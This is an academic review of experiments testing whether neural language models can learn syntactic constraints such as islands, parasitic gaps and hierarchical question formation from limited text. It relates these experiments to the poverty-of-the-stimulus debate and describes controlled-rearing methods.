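The first argument concerns sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". People struggle with them, and the difficulty grows with each added clause. The usual explanation is that the grammar allows the sentence but working memory runs out. This distinction doesn't carry over to networks, because there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change their output. The second argument is that people can recognize a sentence as correct but unlikely, or as likely but incorrect.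 For example, speakers know that "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is wrong, even though it is a common slip. A network gives only a probability, and nobody has shown that it represents correctness separately.

Callegari and Simonsen (*Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, 2026) generalize the point by comparing people and networks to birds and airplanes, which fly by different means. They accept tests that measure how well a network performs, but reject conclusions about a network's competence drawn from tests that linguists designed for people.

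Futrell and Mahowald answer that human judgments are also performance. Word frequency, memory and plausibility all affect them, and linguists infer competence by controlling for these influences. This is a good defense of controlled comparisons. But linguists can check whether a person's errors disappear with more time, and they have no equivalent test for a network. The objection is therefore a good reason not to credit networks with a speaker's grammar.

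The objection matters less for the question of what a learner could learn from text. Wilcox and colleagues claim only that a network's predictions are consistent with the right generalization. Ziv and colleagues endorse the objection but still compare probabilities in cases where the correct sentence should also be more likely. The two sides in the dispute about islands therefore share a method, which makes it easier to identify where they disagree.

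### Fillers, gaps and islands

In "I know what the lion devoured yesterday", the word *what* is a filler. Listeners interpret it as the object of *devoured*, where the sentence has a gap. A filler and its gap can be many clauses apart, as in "I know who the footman believed the countess offended at the ball". But some structures block the link. "I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured last night" is ungrammatical because the gap is inside a relative clause. The linguist John Robert Ross named such structures islands in 1967.

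English has about a dozen kinds of island, and similar ones occur in unrelated languages. They are among the best candidates for innate knowledge because children who hear fillers and gaps one or two clauses apart must conclude that any number of clauses can separate them, but must not extend this to islands. Yet Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which children respected some islands as early as age three.

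Wilcox and colleagues test networks with four versions of a sentence:

- filler and gap: "I know what the lion devoured yesterday."
- gap only: "I know that the lion devoured yesterday." (ungrammatical)
- filler only: "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday." (ungrammatical)
- neither: "I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday."

They measure surprisal right after the gap, at *yesterday*, or at the phrase that fills the position, *the gazelle*. The filler effect is the change in surprisal when *what* replaces *that*:

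filler effect = S(with filler) − S(without filler)

interaction = filler effect with a gap − filler effect without a gap

With invented surprisals in bits:

| | Gap (at *yesterday*) | No gap (at *the gazelle*) |
|---|---|---|
| With filler (*what*) | 6 | 13 |
| Without filler (*that*) | 10 | 11 |
| Filler effect | −4 | +2 |

The interaction is −4 − 2 = −6 bits. After *what*, *yesterday* is 2⁴ = 16 times as probable (−4 bits) and *the gazelle* is a quarter as probable (+2 bits). Word frequency cannot produce these effects, since each subtraction compares the same words in two contexts.

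Inside an island, a filler should make no difference. Suppose the filler effects there are −1 with a gap and 0 without one, making the interaction −1. The island has then weakened the interaction between filler and gap by −1 − (−6) = 5 bits.

The effect at the gap is better evidence than the effect at the object. "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle" becomes grammatical if "with" follows, so a perfect learner might not assign *the gazelle* a very low probability.

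### What Wilcox and colleagues found

Wilcox and colleagues tested four neural networks and a 5-gram model. The smallest network was an LSTM trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia, about as much language as an eight-year-old has heard. The others were GPT-2, GPT-3 and a second LSTM trained on a billion words of news.

All four networks linked fillers to gaps, and the n-gram model did not. The link grew weaker with more layers of clauses between filler and gap, but it was still statistically significant with up to five. Sentences that deep are rare. A collection of about 100,000 sentences from children's recordings contained only nine with four embedded clauses, so the result is good evidence that the networks had generalized beyond familiar sentences.

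They then tested seven kinds of island on each network. In 24 of the 28 tests, the interaction was significantly weaker inside the island than outside it. The Wikipedia LSTM passed five of its seven tests and failed on two kinds of island inside subjects, in one case because the interaction was weak even outside the island.

A network might produce this result because complicated clauses block every kind of information. Wilcox and colleagues therefore ran a control with gender. After "The actress got mad after they insulted", a network should still favor *her* over *his*, since islands do not affect pronouns. The preference was as strong inside islands as outside. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) had reported an earlier control, which placed the gap after the island. In one large LSTM, leaving out the filler added only about one bit of surprisal at a gap inside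 an island but two to five bits at a legitimate gap after it, so the network had retained information about the filler through the island.

These controls address an earlier objection by Shammur Chowdhury and Roberto Zamparelli. In 2018 they found that networks also gave low probabilities to complex yes/no questions, which contain no filler, and concluded that the networks were responding to complexity and word position. The four-way design can separate the effect of islands from that of complexity, which is impossible with whole-sentence probabilities.

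The results are less certain for individual islands. In *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018), the Wikipedia LSTM failed on islands that begin with a word like *whether*. It passed in 2021 with the same weights, so the test sentences or the criterion must have changed the result. The criterion is also fairly lenient, because a network passes if the island weakens the link, even if a substantial link remains.

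Wilcox and colleagues conclude that their results refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for these islands. They add that the best remaining evidence for innateness is the similarity of islands across languages, which their experiments do not address.

### Parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement

Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, reply that knowing about islands includes knowing the exceptions. A gap inside an island can be acceptable if there is a second gap outside it. In the parasitic-gap sentence "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", the gap inside the subject is acceptable only because *annoy* also has a gap. The across-the-board sentence "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" has a gap in each half. Both sentences become ungrammatical if *you* fills the gap after *annoy*.

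They tested seven networks, including three of the four that Wilcox and colleagues had used. The smallest were an LSTM and a transformer trained on 8.6 million words of speech to children, about ten months' worth. Next came the Wikipedia LSTM and a transformer trained on the same text. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J had learned from between 8 billion and 402 billion words. For each sentence, Lan and colleagues calculated how strongly the network favored the gap:

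Δ = S(no gap) − S(gap)

A network passes their first criterion if Δ is above zero when the sentence has a filler. GPT-3 passed on 40.9 percent of parasitic gaps, and no other network passed on more than 18.1 percent. On across-the-board sentences, GPT-3 passed 71.6 percent of the time, and no other network did better than 30.1 percent.

The frequency of *you* after *annoy* can distort the first criterion. A network passes the second criterion if Δ is higher with a filler than without one. For example, if *you* and *soon* have surprisals of 3 and 7 bits after *who* (Δ = −4), and 2 and 9 bits after *that* (Δ = −7), the network fails the first criterion but passes the second, because the filler made the gap more likely. The difference between the two Δ values is the interaction from the four-way design with its sign reversed.

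Scores were higher by the second criterion for every network except the smallest LSTM. GPT-3 and GPT-J did well, and GPT-2 stayed below 80 percent. But the Wikipedia transformer passed on only 14.4 percent of parasitic gaps, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A network would be expected to score this low if it allowed each filler only one gap and treated *who* as used up after "talking to". The frequency of *you* cannot explain the low score.

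All the test sentences come from templates. Lan and colleagues generated 8,064 sets for parasitic gaps by varying the words in one basic pattern, which rules out results that depend on particular words but not flaws in the pattern. They point out that a network could pass the second criterion just by associating *who* with *soon* and *that* with *you*. In their main example, the supposedly ungrammatical "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" also closely resembles "I know what John's cooking is going to annoy you soon", which is grammatical. Most of the test sentences avoid this problem because they have subjects such as "John's failure to dance with".

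### How the two teams reach opposite conclusions

The two sets of results are compatible. A learner that links each filler to one gap, and never to a gap inside an island, would pass Wilcox and colleagues' tests but fail on parasitic gaps. The teams disagree about how much of the grammar a network must acquire. Wilcox and colleagues look for the link between fillers and gaps and the islands that block it, while Lan and colleagues require the whole system, including its exceptions. In their view, a network that learns a cruder rule has not acquired that system.

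Lan and colleagues are right that the earlier results do not show that the whole system is learnable from a child's input. GPT-3's better scores do not show this either, because its training text amounts to about 10,300 years of language exposure. But their results do not renew support for the claim that learners need innate knowledge to acquire the basic islands. They also leave open whether the small networks failed because the text lacked the necessary evidence or because the networks were poor learners.

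Lan and colleagues retrained the Wikipedia transformer twice, each time adding 200 sentences for one construction to the training data. Half of these sentences had both a filler and the gaps, and half had neither. They were simpler than the test sentences, so the network could not pass the test by memorizing the added sentences.

| Construction | Criterion | Original text | With added sentences |
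|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | first | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps | second | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board | first | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board | second | 56.7% | 97.2% |

Lan and colleagues tentatively infer that the network could learn these constructions but that the original text was too poor to learn them from. But they trained only one network on each enriched text, and the improvement on parasitic gaps is small by the first criterion. The added sentences also share much of the test's vocabulary and overall pattern, so the network may just have learned to associate *who* with *soon*.

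If the improvement is real, it also poses a problem for nativists. The Wikipedia text has about 3 million sentences, so 100 parasitic gaps are about one sentence in 30,000. A learner that benefits from such rare examples does not need rich input. Whether children's input is too poor then depends on how often they hear parasitic gaps and at what age they master them.

### Later tests

Linguists treat questions, clefts ("It is these snacks that Mary bought") and topicalized sentences ("These snacks, Mary bought") as instances of one dependency. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network does too in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*. They added 864 cleft sentences to the Wikipedia text and retrained the LSTM. It improved on islands in clefts, but it still did not learn the dependency in topicalized sentences, and it got worse on islands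 in sentences like "These snacks are tough to buy". When they added 864 topicalized sentences instead, the network learned that a gap needs a filler but not that a filler needs a gap.

They conclude that the network learns each construction separately. The second experiment supports this better than the first. The original network already handled simple clefts, so it may have learned little about fillers and gaps in general from seeing more of them.

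Howitt and colleagues also found that the interaction can hide a failure. Suppose that outside an island, the filler effect is −5 with a gap and −1 without one. The −1 has the wrong sign, since a filler should make an object more surprising. Inside the island, both effects are −1. The interaction goes from −4 to 0, which looks as if the network has learned the island, even though it was wrong about objects throughout. This happened with clefts. Howitt and colleagues therefore examined each half of the design separately and added a stricter criterion, that filler effects inside an island should be close to zero. The original network did not meet it for any construction. Yang and colleagues mention that networks trained on 10 to 100 million words also failed on two kinds of island under stricter evaluation.

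Norwegian provides a different test because it allows some gaps that English does not. Its speakers can say the equivalent of "That was the book that I wondered whether he had read". A learner with a general bias against complicated clauses would get one of the two languages wrong. For *Learning filler-gap dependencies with neural language models* (2025), Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on about 100 million words of each language. The networks captured some of the differences, but they also treated some English islands as if they allowed gaps. They linked fillers to gaps across several clauses, but the link weakened sharply when *that* introduced each clause. People's judgments of sentences with two such clauses show no similar effect.

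The team had been more optimistic in an earlier paper, *Neural Networks Can Learn Patterns of Island-insensitivity in Norwegian*. They now conclude that the evidence does not support the claim that filler-gap dependencies and islands can be learned without language-specific biases. That conclusion is reasonable for the claim as a whole, but two network designs trained on encyclopedia text are not enough to show that the claim is false.

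Ziv and colleagues' 2026 tests, in which only LLaMA mostly favored the grammatical versions, included newer networks but used only the first, frequency-sensitive criterion. They therefore add less to the case against learnability than the number of networks suggests. The tests also covered a third construction. English speakers accept "Who did you say loves Sue?" but reject "Who did you say that loves Sue?", although *that* is optional when the gap is the object. Ziv and colleagues cite counts by the linguist Colin Phillips from 11,308 utterances to children:

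| Position of the gap | Without *that* | With *that* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 13 | 0 |
| Object or other non-subject | 159 | 2 |

The zero is very weak evidence for the rule. If *that* were as rare with subject gaps as with other gaps, the sample should contain only about 13 × 2/161 ≈ 0.16 examples. In a million utterances the expected number would be about 14, and a child who kept track could learn something from their absence. After "Who did you say that", the networks mostly gave the verb (*loves*) a higher probability than the name (*Sue*), the opposite of what the rule predicts. But verbs and names also differ in how common they are, so a fairer test would compare each word's probability with and without *that*.

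## Which rule a network picks when its training data fit two

When a network trained on ordinary text fails a test of grammar, the text may have lacked the necessary evidence, or the network may have had the wrong inductive bias. Researchers can separate these explanations by writing the training data themselves. In the ambiguous-training design, they train a network on examples that fit both the hierarchical and the linear rule, then test it on sentences for which the two rules give different results. No training example distinguishes the rules, so which one the network learns depends on its bias and any indirect evidence in the data.

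### From training examples to diverging predictions

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained networks on an artificial fragment of English with a 66-word vocabulary. Each example paired a sentence with an instruction to repeat it or turn it into a question. None of the 120,000 training examples asked for a question from a sentence with a relative clause in its subject.

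| Sentence | Instruction | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newt can confuse my yak. | question | Can the newt confuse my yak? | same | yes |
| The newt can confuse my yak who will sleep. | question | Can the newt confuse my yak who will sleep? | same | yes |
| The newt who will sleep can confuse my yak. | repeat | (no auxiliary moves) | same | yes |
| The newt who will sleep can confuse my yak. | question | Can the newt who will sleep confuse my yak? | Will the newt who sleep can confuse my yak? | no |

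Without the examples to repeat, a network could reasonably learn a grammar in which subjects never contain relative clauses, and the test in the last row would be unfair.

Networks often garble the rest of a long question, so researchers usually look only at its first word. In the last row, *can* indicates the hierarchical rule and *will* the linear one. A network's hierarchical score is the percentage of its test questions that begin with the main auxiliary, from 0 if it always follows the linear rule to 100 if it always follows the hierarchical one.

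The training data fit both rules for forming questions, but other sentences in the data can give hints of hierarchy. In one version of the language, the networks had to repeat sentences like "The walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks", where *do* agrees with the distant *walruses* rather than the nearby *newt*. A high score therefore does not prove that a network had a strong hierarchical bias from the start, since it may have needed hints like this one.

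### Recurrent and tree-structured networks

McCoy and colleagues trained 1,200 recurrent networks, 100 with different random starting weights for each combination of six designs and two versions of the language. The designs were simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a relative of the LSTM), each with and without attention, a mechanism for looking back at individual words of the input. Only the GRU with attention showed a strong preference for moving the main auxiliary. The GRU without attention and most LSTMs moved the first auxiliary almost every time, although one LSTM with attention had a nearly perfect score for moving the main auxiliary. All six designs moved the main auxiliary more often when the language included agreement.

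Futrell and Mahowald summarize these networks as having learned a linear rule. Their summary leaves out the result McCoy and colleagues emphasized, that one design tended to learn the hierarchical rule even though nothing forced it to.

The complete questions from that design were less accurate than their first words. Only 3 percent had the main auxiliary at the front and the other auxiliaries in the right order. Another 21 percent had the main auxiliary both at the front and in its original position, as in "Could his newt who can giggle could swim?", a common mistake among children. But in 24 percent, the network put the main auxiliary at the front and deleted the other one, as in "Could his newt who giggle could swim?" Crain and Nakayama never observed a child doing this.

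A network could also choose the right auxiliary for reasons unrelated to hierarchy, so McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, added a second task, converting past-tense sentences to the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims", but a linear rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun gives *swim*. The training data again fitted both rules. On questions, GRUs with one kind of attention had a median score of 78 percent, and simple recurrent networks with another kind had 64 percent. On the tense task, no standard recurrent design had a median above 4 percent. The preference on questions was therefore not a general hierarchical bias.

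The only design that did well on both tasks was a tree-structured network, which combines words into phrases in an order that the researchers supply for each sentence. Its median scores were 99 percent on questions and 94 percent on tense, but they fell to 5 and 7 percent when the supplied phrases were incorrect. Correct phrases were not enough without the tree-structured design, since a standard GRU that received them as brackets in the text scored only 35 and 0 percent.

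Tree-structured networks could still learn linear rules. When McCoy and colleagues trained them on questions produced by the linear rule, the networks learned it perfectly. Their bias was therefore a soft one, of the kind Futrell and Mahowald describe.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning syntax as people do may require built-in syntactic structure. The tree-structured network is weak support for nativism, however, because it received the correct analysis of every sentence, which a child has to work out. McCoy and colleagues point out that children might work it out from intonation or meaning, without innate knowledge of particular trees.

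### Transformers and speech to children

Recurrent networks might favor linear rules because they take in words one at a time, so Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, gave transformers the same test. Over ten seeds, the transformers' median score on questions was 0.03 percent, lower than that of any recurrent design in the comparison.

Transformers also followed linear rules on the tense task and on two new ones. One was to negate sentences like "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing", where *not* belongs in the main clause, but all the networks put it in the first clause. The other was to work out who *himself* refers to in "The boy by the king sees himself". Transformers mostly chose the king, who is nearer, while LSTMs without attention chose the boy in a median of 65.8 percent of cases. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers do well on grammar benchmarks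 because of their enormous training sets, not because their design has a useful bias.

All these training sets were artificial, and real speech to children might contain better clues. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on about 8.5 million words from CHILDES, a database of recordings of children and the adults around them. The text may have included a few questions that fit only the correct rule, but those would only have helped the networks learn it. Both kinds of network predicted new speech better than a 5-gram model, with perplexities of about 20, compared with 24.

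In one experiment, the networks chose among six versions of each question, which differed in which auxiliary was at the front and which was missing from its original place. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct version is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", but the networks most often chose "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" Two of the six versions depend only on hierarchical structure. The LSTMs chose one of those two in 26 percent of cases and the transformers in 27 percent, while picking at random would give 33 percent.

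In another experiment, Yedetore and colleagues trained the networks on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions from the same recordings. For ordinary sentences, the networks almost always got the first word of the question right. For the deciding sentences, their first word followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. But neither rule describes the networks' behavior well. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually began the question with the same word regardless of its position in the statement, and with others they usually chose an auxiliary that was not in the statement.

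Yedetore and colleagues think their results favor the view that learners need a hierarchical bias. They reason that LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners of language available, so these networks would have found any clear evidence in the speech. This reasoning relies on the weak premise of the argument from failure. The networks also received fewer words than many children hear by the age of three, a number Yedetore and colleagues put at 10 to 33 million.

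More text may not be enough to change the result, though. MSGS tests whether networks tend toward linguistic generalizations or superficial ones, with scores below zero indicating the superficial ones. Bazin and colleagues report that most entries in the first BabyLM Challenge, which limited training text to 100 million words, scored below zero.

### Longer training and a different objective

Petty and Frank had used early stopping, which ends training once a network stops improving on new examples of the familiar kind and usually keeps it from memorizing its data. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, kept training for 300,000 steps, long after the networks had mastered the familiar sentences. The average hierarchical score on questions rose from below 40 percent, at the point where early stopping would have ended training,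 to nearly 90 percent by the end. On the tense task, it rose from below 50 to nearly 80 percent.

The researchers called this structural grokking, after an earlier finding that networks sometimes start handling new cases long after fitting their training data. Among networks with two to ten layers, those in the middle of the range showed structural grokking most often, and the shallowest and deepest rarely or never did.

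Murty and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to early stopping and the wrong number of layers. But they had changed something else too. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that the studies also differed in their training objective, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For example, the statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the instruction to form a question, and the question itself make up 21 items, including punctuation. Under the language-modeling objective, the network has to predict all of them:

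loss = −Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to 21

Here sᵢ is the item at position i. The earlier studies used a sequence-to-sequence objective, which includes only the terms from 12 to 21, so their networks received the statement as input but were not trained to predict it.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, with five seeds each. Only language modeling led to high scores on every task. It averaged 76 percent on English questions, and some seeds reached 100. No other objective averaged more than 60 percent, even when they tried other network sizes. GRUs also learned the hierarchical rule for questions under language modeling but not under the sequence-to-sequence objective.

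So the training objective was at least partly responsible for the earlier failures. Training length also mattered, because Murty and colleagues' networks scored low early in training even though they were trained as language models.

The right objective is not enough by itself. Yedetore and colleagues also trained their networks to predict every word, including the words of the statements, and their behavior was still mostly linear. So something about the artificial sentences must also have helped.

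### Simplicity and the whole language

Chomsky argued that general-purpose learning would favor the linear rule, on the assumption that it is simpler than the hierarchical one. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical rule may be simpler for a learner that has to predict whole sentences. They build on a 2011 study in which Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier argued that an ideal learner could infer from speech to children that the language has a hierarchical grammar.

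The reasoning uses Bayes' rule. For a grammar G and data D,

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G)

P(D | G) measures how well the grammar fits the data. P(G), the prior probability, is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. The best grammar has the highest product of the two, or equivalently the highest sum of their logarithms. Katzir defines the best theory using this sum with the signs reversed.

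Ahuja and colleagues applied this to subject-verb agreement, using four kinds of grammar. The context-free grammar builds nested phrases and makes the verb agree with its subject. The regular grammar adds words from left to right and makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. The other two are a list of memorized sentence types and a grammar that allows words in any order. There were two data sets, one with 120 sentence types and one with 12, and both fitted either agreement rule.

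| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free (hierarchical) | −367 | −639 | **−1,006** | −203 |
| Regular (linear) | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Memorized list | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | **−172** |

With 120 types, the context-free grammar fits 23 units worse than the regular one but is 252 units simpler. It needs 38 rules, while the regular grammar needs 63 because it cannot reuse a phrase in different positions. With only 12 types, the data vary too little to justify the complexity of either, and the any-order grammar scores best.

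Transformers behaved in a broadly similar way. Those trained on 120 types chose the hierarchically correct main verb almost every time, while those trained on 12 types did so about half the time, showing no preference for either rule.

This is a good reply to Chomsky's argument from simplicity. Moving the first auxiliary is a simple rule if we consider only questions, but a learner that needs nested phrases for the rest of the language can also use them for questions with little added complexity. The reply works only if the learner can represent hierarchical grammars, though this ability need not be specific to language.

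The evidence that this account explains what networks do is weaker. It consists of a match between an ideal learner and transformers on two artificial data sets, and Ahuja and colleagues describe the match as a correlation. If it holds more widely, it would weaken Katzir's complaint that training rewards only fit to the data, because the networks would be behaving as if simplicity counted too.

### Competing rules in one network

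An average of 76 percent could mean that every network follows the hierarchical rule about three-quarters of the time, or that most networks always follow it and the rest never do. Ahuja and colleagues found that a partly trained network can contain both rules at once. They took a transformer that scored 30 percent and removed some of its attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier words. When they used 100 deciding questions to choose which heads to keep, the smaller network scored 100 percent. With a different choice of heads, it scored 0 percent but still handled the familiar sentences perfectly.

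The same procedure found neither rule in untrained networks, so removing heads had not itself created the rules. Both rules remained detectable for most of training. But when Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that distinguished between the two rules, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the linear rule.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) showed that the training sentences affect which rule a network learns. They kept the ambiguous questions and changed only the sentences the network had to repeat. In a center-embedded sentence, a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." In a right-branching sentence, the relative clause comes at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait."

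The networks strongly favored the hierarchical rule when they had only center-embedded sentences to repeat, but none of 50 seeds led to it when they had only right-branching sentences or nothing to repeat. Qin and colleagues suggest that center-embedded sentences force the network to keep track of phrases because short word sequences are a poor guide to which verb goes with which subject.

This evidence is indirect, since the sentences that determined which rule the network learned for questions were not questions. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) extends the idea by providing the evidence for a hierarchical rule in one language and testing the network on another. A shortage of such evidence may also explain why speech to children had so little effect in Yedetore and colleagues' experiments. Sentences in CHILDES average five words, which leaves little room for a relative clause inside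 a subject. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on a mixture with 1 percent center-embedded sentences reliably learned the linear rule.

Qin and colleagues also measured how much each network's score changed between checkpoints during training. Every network with a stable score ended at either 100 or 0 percent. The others kept switching between the rules, and switching was more common when the data contained both kinds of sentence. With some mixtures, networks that differed only in their random seeds stabilized at opposite scores.

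The variety of the center-embedded examples also mattered. When these had fewer than 5 distinct sentence structures, networks memorized those structures and did not extend the rule to others. Networks were unstable with 5 to 20 structures and reliably settled on the hierarchical rule with 50 or more. Every network was almost perfect on familiar sentences, so none of these differences showed up there.

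### Why "networks prefer the linear rule" is not a finding

Each comparison in this table holds most or all of the other conditions fixed:

| What changed | Hierarchical score |
|---|---|
| Attention added to a GRU (McCoy and colleagues, 2020) | from 1% to 78% |
| Same GRU, tense task instead of questions | from 78% to 0% |
| Random seed only, simple recurrent network with attention | between 17% and 90% |
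| Longer training (Murty and colleagues) | from under 40% to nearly 90% |
| Language modeling instead of another objective (Ahuja and colleagues) | from 60% at most to 76% |
| Center-embedded instead of right-branching sentences to repeat (Qin and colleagues) | from no seeds hierarchical to most |

The preference for a rule therefore depends on the combination of design, objective, training length and data, and it is often only a tendency across seeds. A small sample of seeds can hide this variation. If a design settled on each rule half the time, five runs would still all agree in 1 case out of 16. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 50 percent may not describe any network in the sample.

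The early results therefore gave the argument from failure less support than one might expect from their number. McCoy and colleagues trained more than 3,500 networks for the 2020 study, and Petty and Frank added another design and two more tasks. But all these networks were trained on the same sequence-to-sequence objective, so their failures were not independent.

The later successes do refute the claim that a network without built-in trees cannot choose the hierarchical rule from ambiguous examples. They are less useful as evidence about children. Ahuja and colleagues' networks went through 100,000 sentences 24 times, and the sentences came from a small artificial grammar that happened to contain plenty of center embedding. The closest approximation to a child's input, in Yedetore and colleagues' study, still produced mostly linear behavior. Nobody in this line of work has combined natural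 speech to children with the very long training that helped in the artificial case. (Other researchers have deleted the direct evidence from natural text, which makes for a more realistic version of the ambiguous design.)

### Giving a network a bias on purpose

Researchers can also try to build a bias into a network rather than infer it from the network's behavior. Tree-structured networks do this, but someone has to mark the phrases in each sentence for them. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, avoided that requirement by adding a stack, a form of memory in which the last item stored is the first one out. A stack suits nested phrases because the phrase that opened last has to close first. Trained on plain sentences, transformers with a stack that could pursue several analyses at once generalized best on several tests of hierarchical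 bias. A stack is useful for any nested structure, such as brackets in arithmetic, so the bias it adds is not specific to language.

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, left the design alone and changed the starting weights. They began with a Bayesian model that assigns a prior probability to artificial languages, higher for those with shorter definitions. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, with the definition "one or more copies of AB". They then ran the following procedure thousands of times:

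1. Draw a language from the model's prior.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on a few strings from that language.
3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a future copy would make fewer errors.

The resulting network starts out ready to learn simple languages quickly. It came close to the Bayesian model's performance on 56 languages it had not encountered before, and it needed about a tenth as many examples as a standard network to reach a given level of performance. It took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian model took up to seven days.

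McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on 8.5 million words of speech to children, more than the Bayesian model can handle. It outperformed a standard network on recursion (phrases within phrases of the same kind) and on priming (the influence of recent sentences on what comes next). The tenfold reduction in data came from tests on artificial languages, so it does not show that the network could learn English from a tenth of the text. McCoy and Griffiths use the method to build a learner with a known bias and see what that bias contributes. They do not claim that children acquire their biases this way.

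*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) denies that the network has acquired a Bayesian prior. A prior would keep favoring simple languages throughout learning, whereas favorable starting weights only give the network a head start. The comment notes that McCoy and Griffiths stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the training strings when there were 10 or 100 of them. When Well and colleagues continued training, the networks fitted the training strings better but became worse at predicting new ones. This happened with all 56 languages, though much more clearly with some than with others. Longer training thus had the opposite effect from what Murty and colleagues observed.

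They also criticize the scoring, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network had a perfect score, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As. Training on 100,000 strings raised that limit only to 45. The Bayesian model had learned the actual rule, which works for any number of As.

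The objection about priors is partly a matter of definition, because starting weights that make a network favor some generalizations give it an inductive bias. The experiments are a stronger objection, because they show that this bias fades with further training and that the network learned an approximation to the counting rule, though the approximation extended well beyond the strings it had seen. The advantage over a standard network remains, since McCoy and Griffiths scored both the same way.

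A bias that helps with artificial languages may also do little for the constructions in the dispute about innate grammar. Yang and colleagues gave networks three other biases and trained them on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. The networks' general grammar scores improved more consistently than their scores on those constructions.

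## Controlled rearing: changing what a network learns from

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument assumes that a learner without innate help needs deciding sentences to learn the hierarchical rule. Researchers can test this assumption by deleting such sentences from a training text, training a new network on what remains, and comparing it with a network trained on the full text. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, call this method controlled rearing, a term from research on animals.

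In the animal studies, researchers withhold some normal experience from a young animal and see what fails to develop. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper kept kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day inside a cylinder painted with stripes of one orientation. The kittens later behaved as if they were nearly blind to stripes at right angles to the familiar ones. The equivalent experiment on grammar would mean controlling everything a child hears for years, which would be unethical. Growing up without enough language does lasting harm, and nobody could predict what else a child would fail to learn if adults withheld even one construction.

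### What the comparison measures

Let A(T, s) be the accuracy of a network trained on text T from random seed s, and let E be the sentences that the researchers remove. The effect of E is

A(T, s) − A(T without E, s)

Researchers can match two networks more closely than two kittens from one litter, which still have different genes. The networks can have the same design, starting weights and order of training sentences, so a difference between them must come from the change in the text. Removing sentences also shortens the text, so researchers either add other sentences to make up the length or compare the network with one whose training text lost the same number of random sentences.

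In a talk on a "Language Deprivation Experiment", Warstadt (2023) separates two questions that this design can answer: whether direct evidence has a causal effect, and whether indirect evidence is sufficient. The first depends on the difference between the scores with and without the direct evidence, and the second depends on the score without it. If removing the direct evidence lowers a network's accuracy on a two-way choice from 90 to 75 percent, that evidence helped, but the network learned a good deal without it.

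The talk also explains why earlier results left the second question open. Networks first trained on a large body of ordinary text usually adopted the linguistic rule, unlike most networks trained from scratch on ambiguous artificial data. But the ordinary text contained some direct evidence for that rule. Warstadt therefore planned 48 masked models, with three runs for each combination of filtered or unfiltered text, written or spoken language, and four sizes from 1 million to 1 billion words.

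### A child's worth of text

Yang and colleagues collect three estimates of how many words children hear by the age of five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. Ziv and colleagues assumed 30,000 words a day, which would come to about 55 million over five years, toward the high end of these estimates.

The BabyLM Challenge has made training on such amounts common. It has run every year since 2023 and provides texts of 10 million and 100 million words, with a large share of transcribed speech. In the 2024 round, the best entry combined next-word prediction with masked prediction in one network. The organizers also found that entries using more computation tended to score higher, even though the amount of text was capped. One way to use more computation is to go over the same text many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. In 2025 the organizers limited entrants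 to ten passes.

Studies outside the challenge often allow more training. Yang and colleagues set a maximum of 100,000 training steps, each covering 32 passages of 512 word pieces. That is about 1.6 billion word pieces, or more than 100 passes through their smallest text, although training ended sooner if a network stopped improving. A figure such as "10 million words" therefore gives the size of the training text, not the amount of training.

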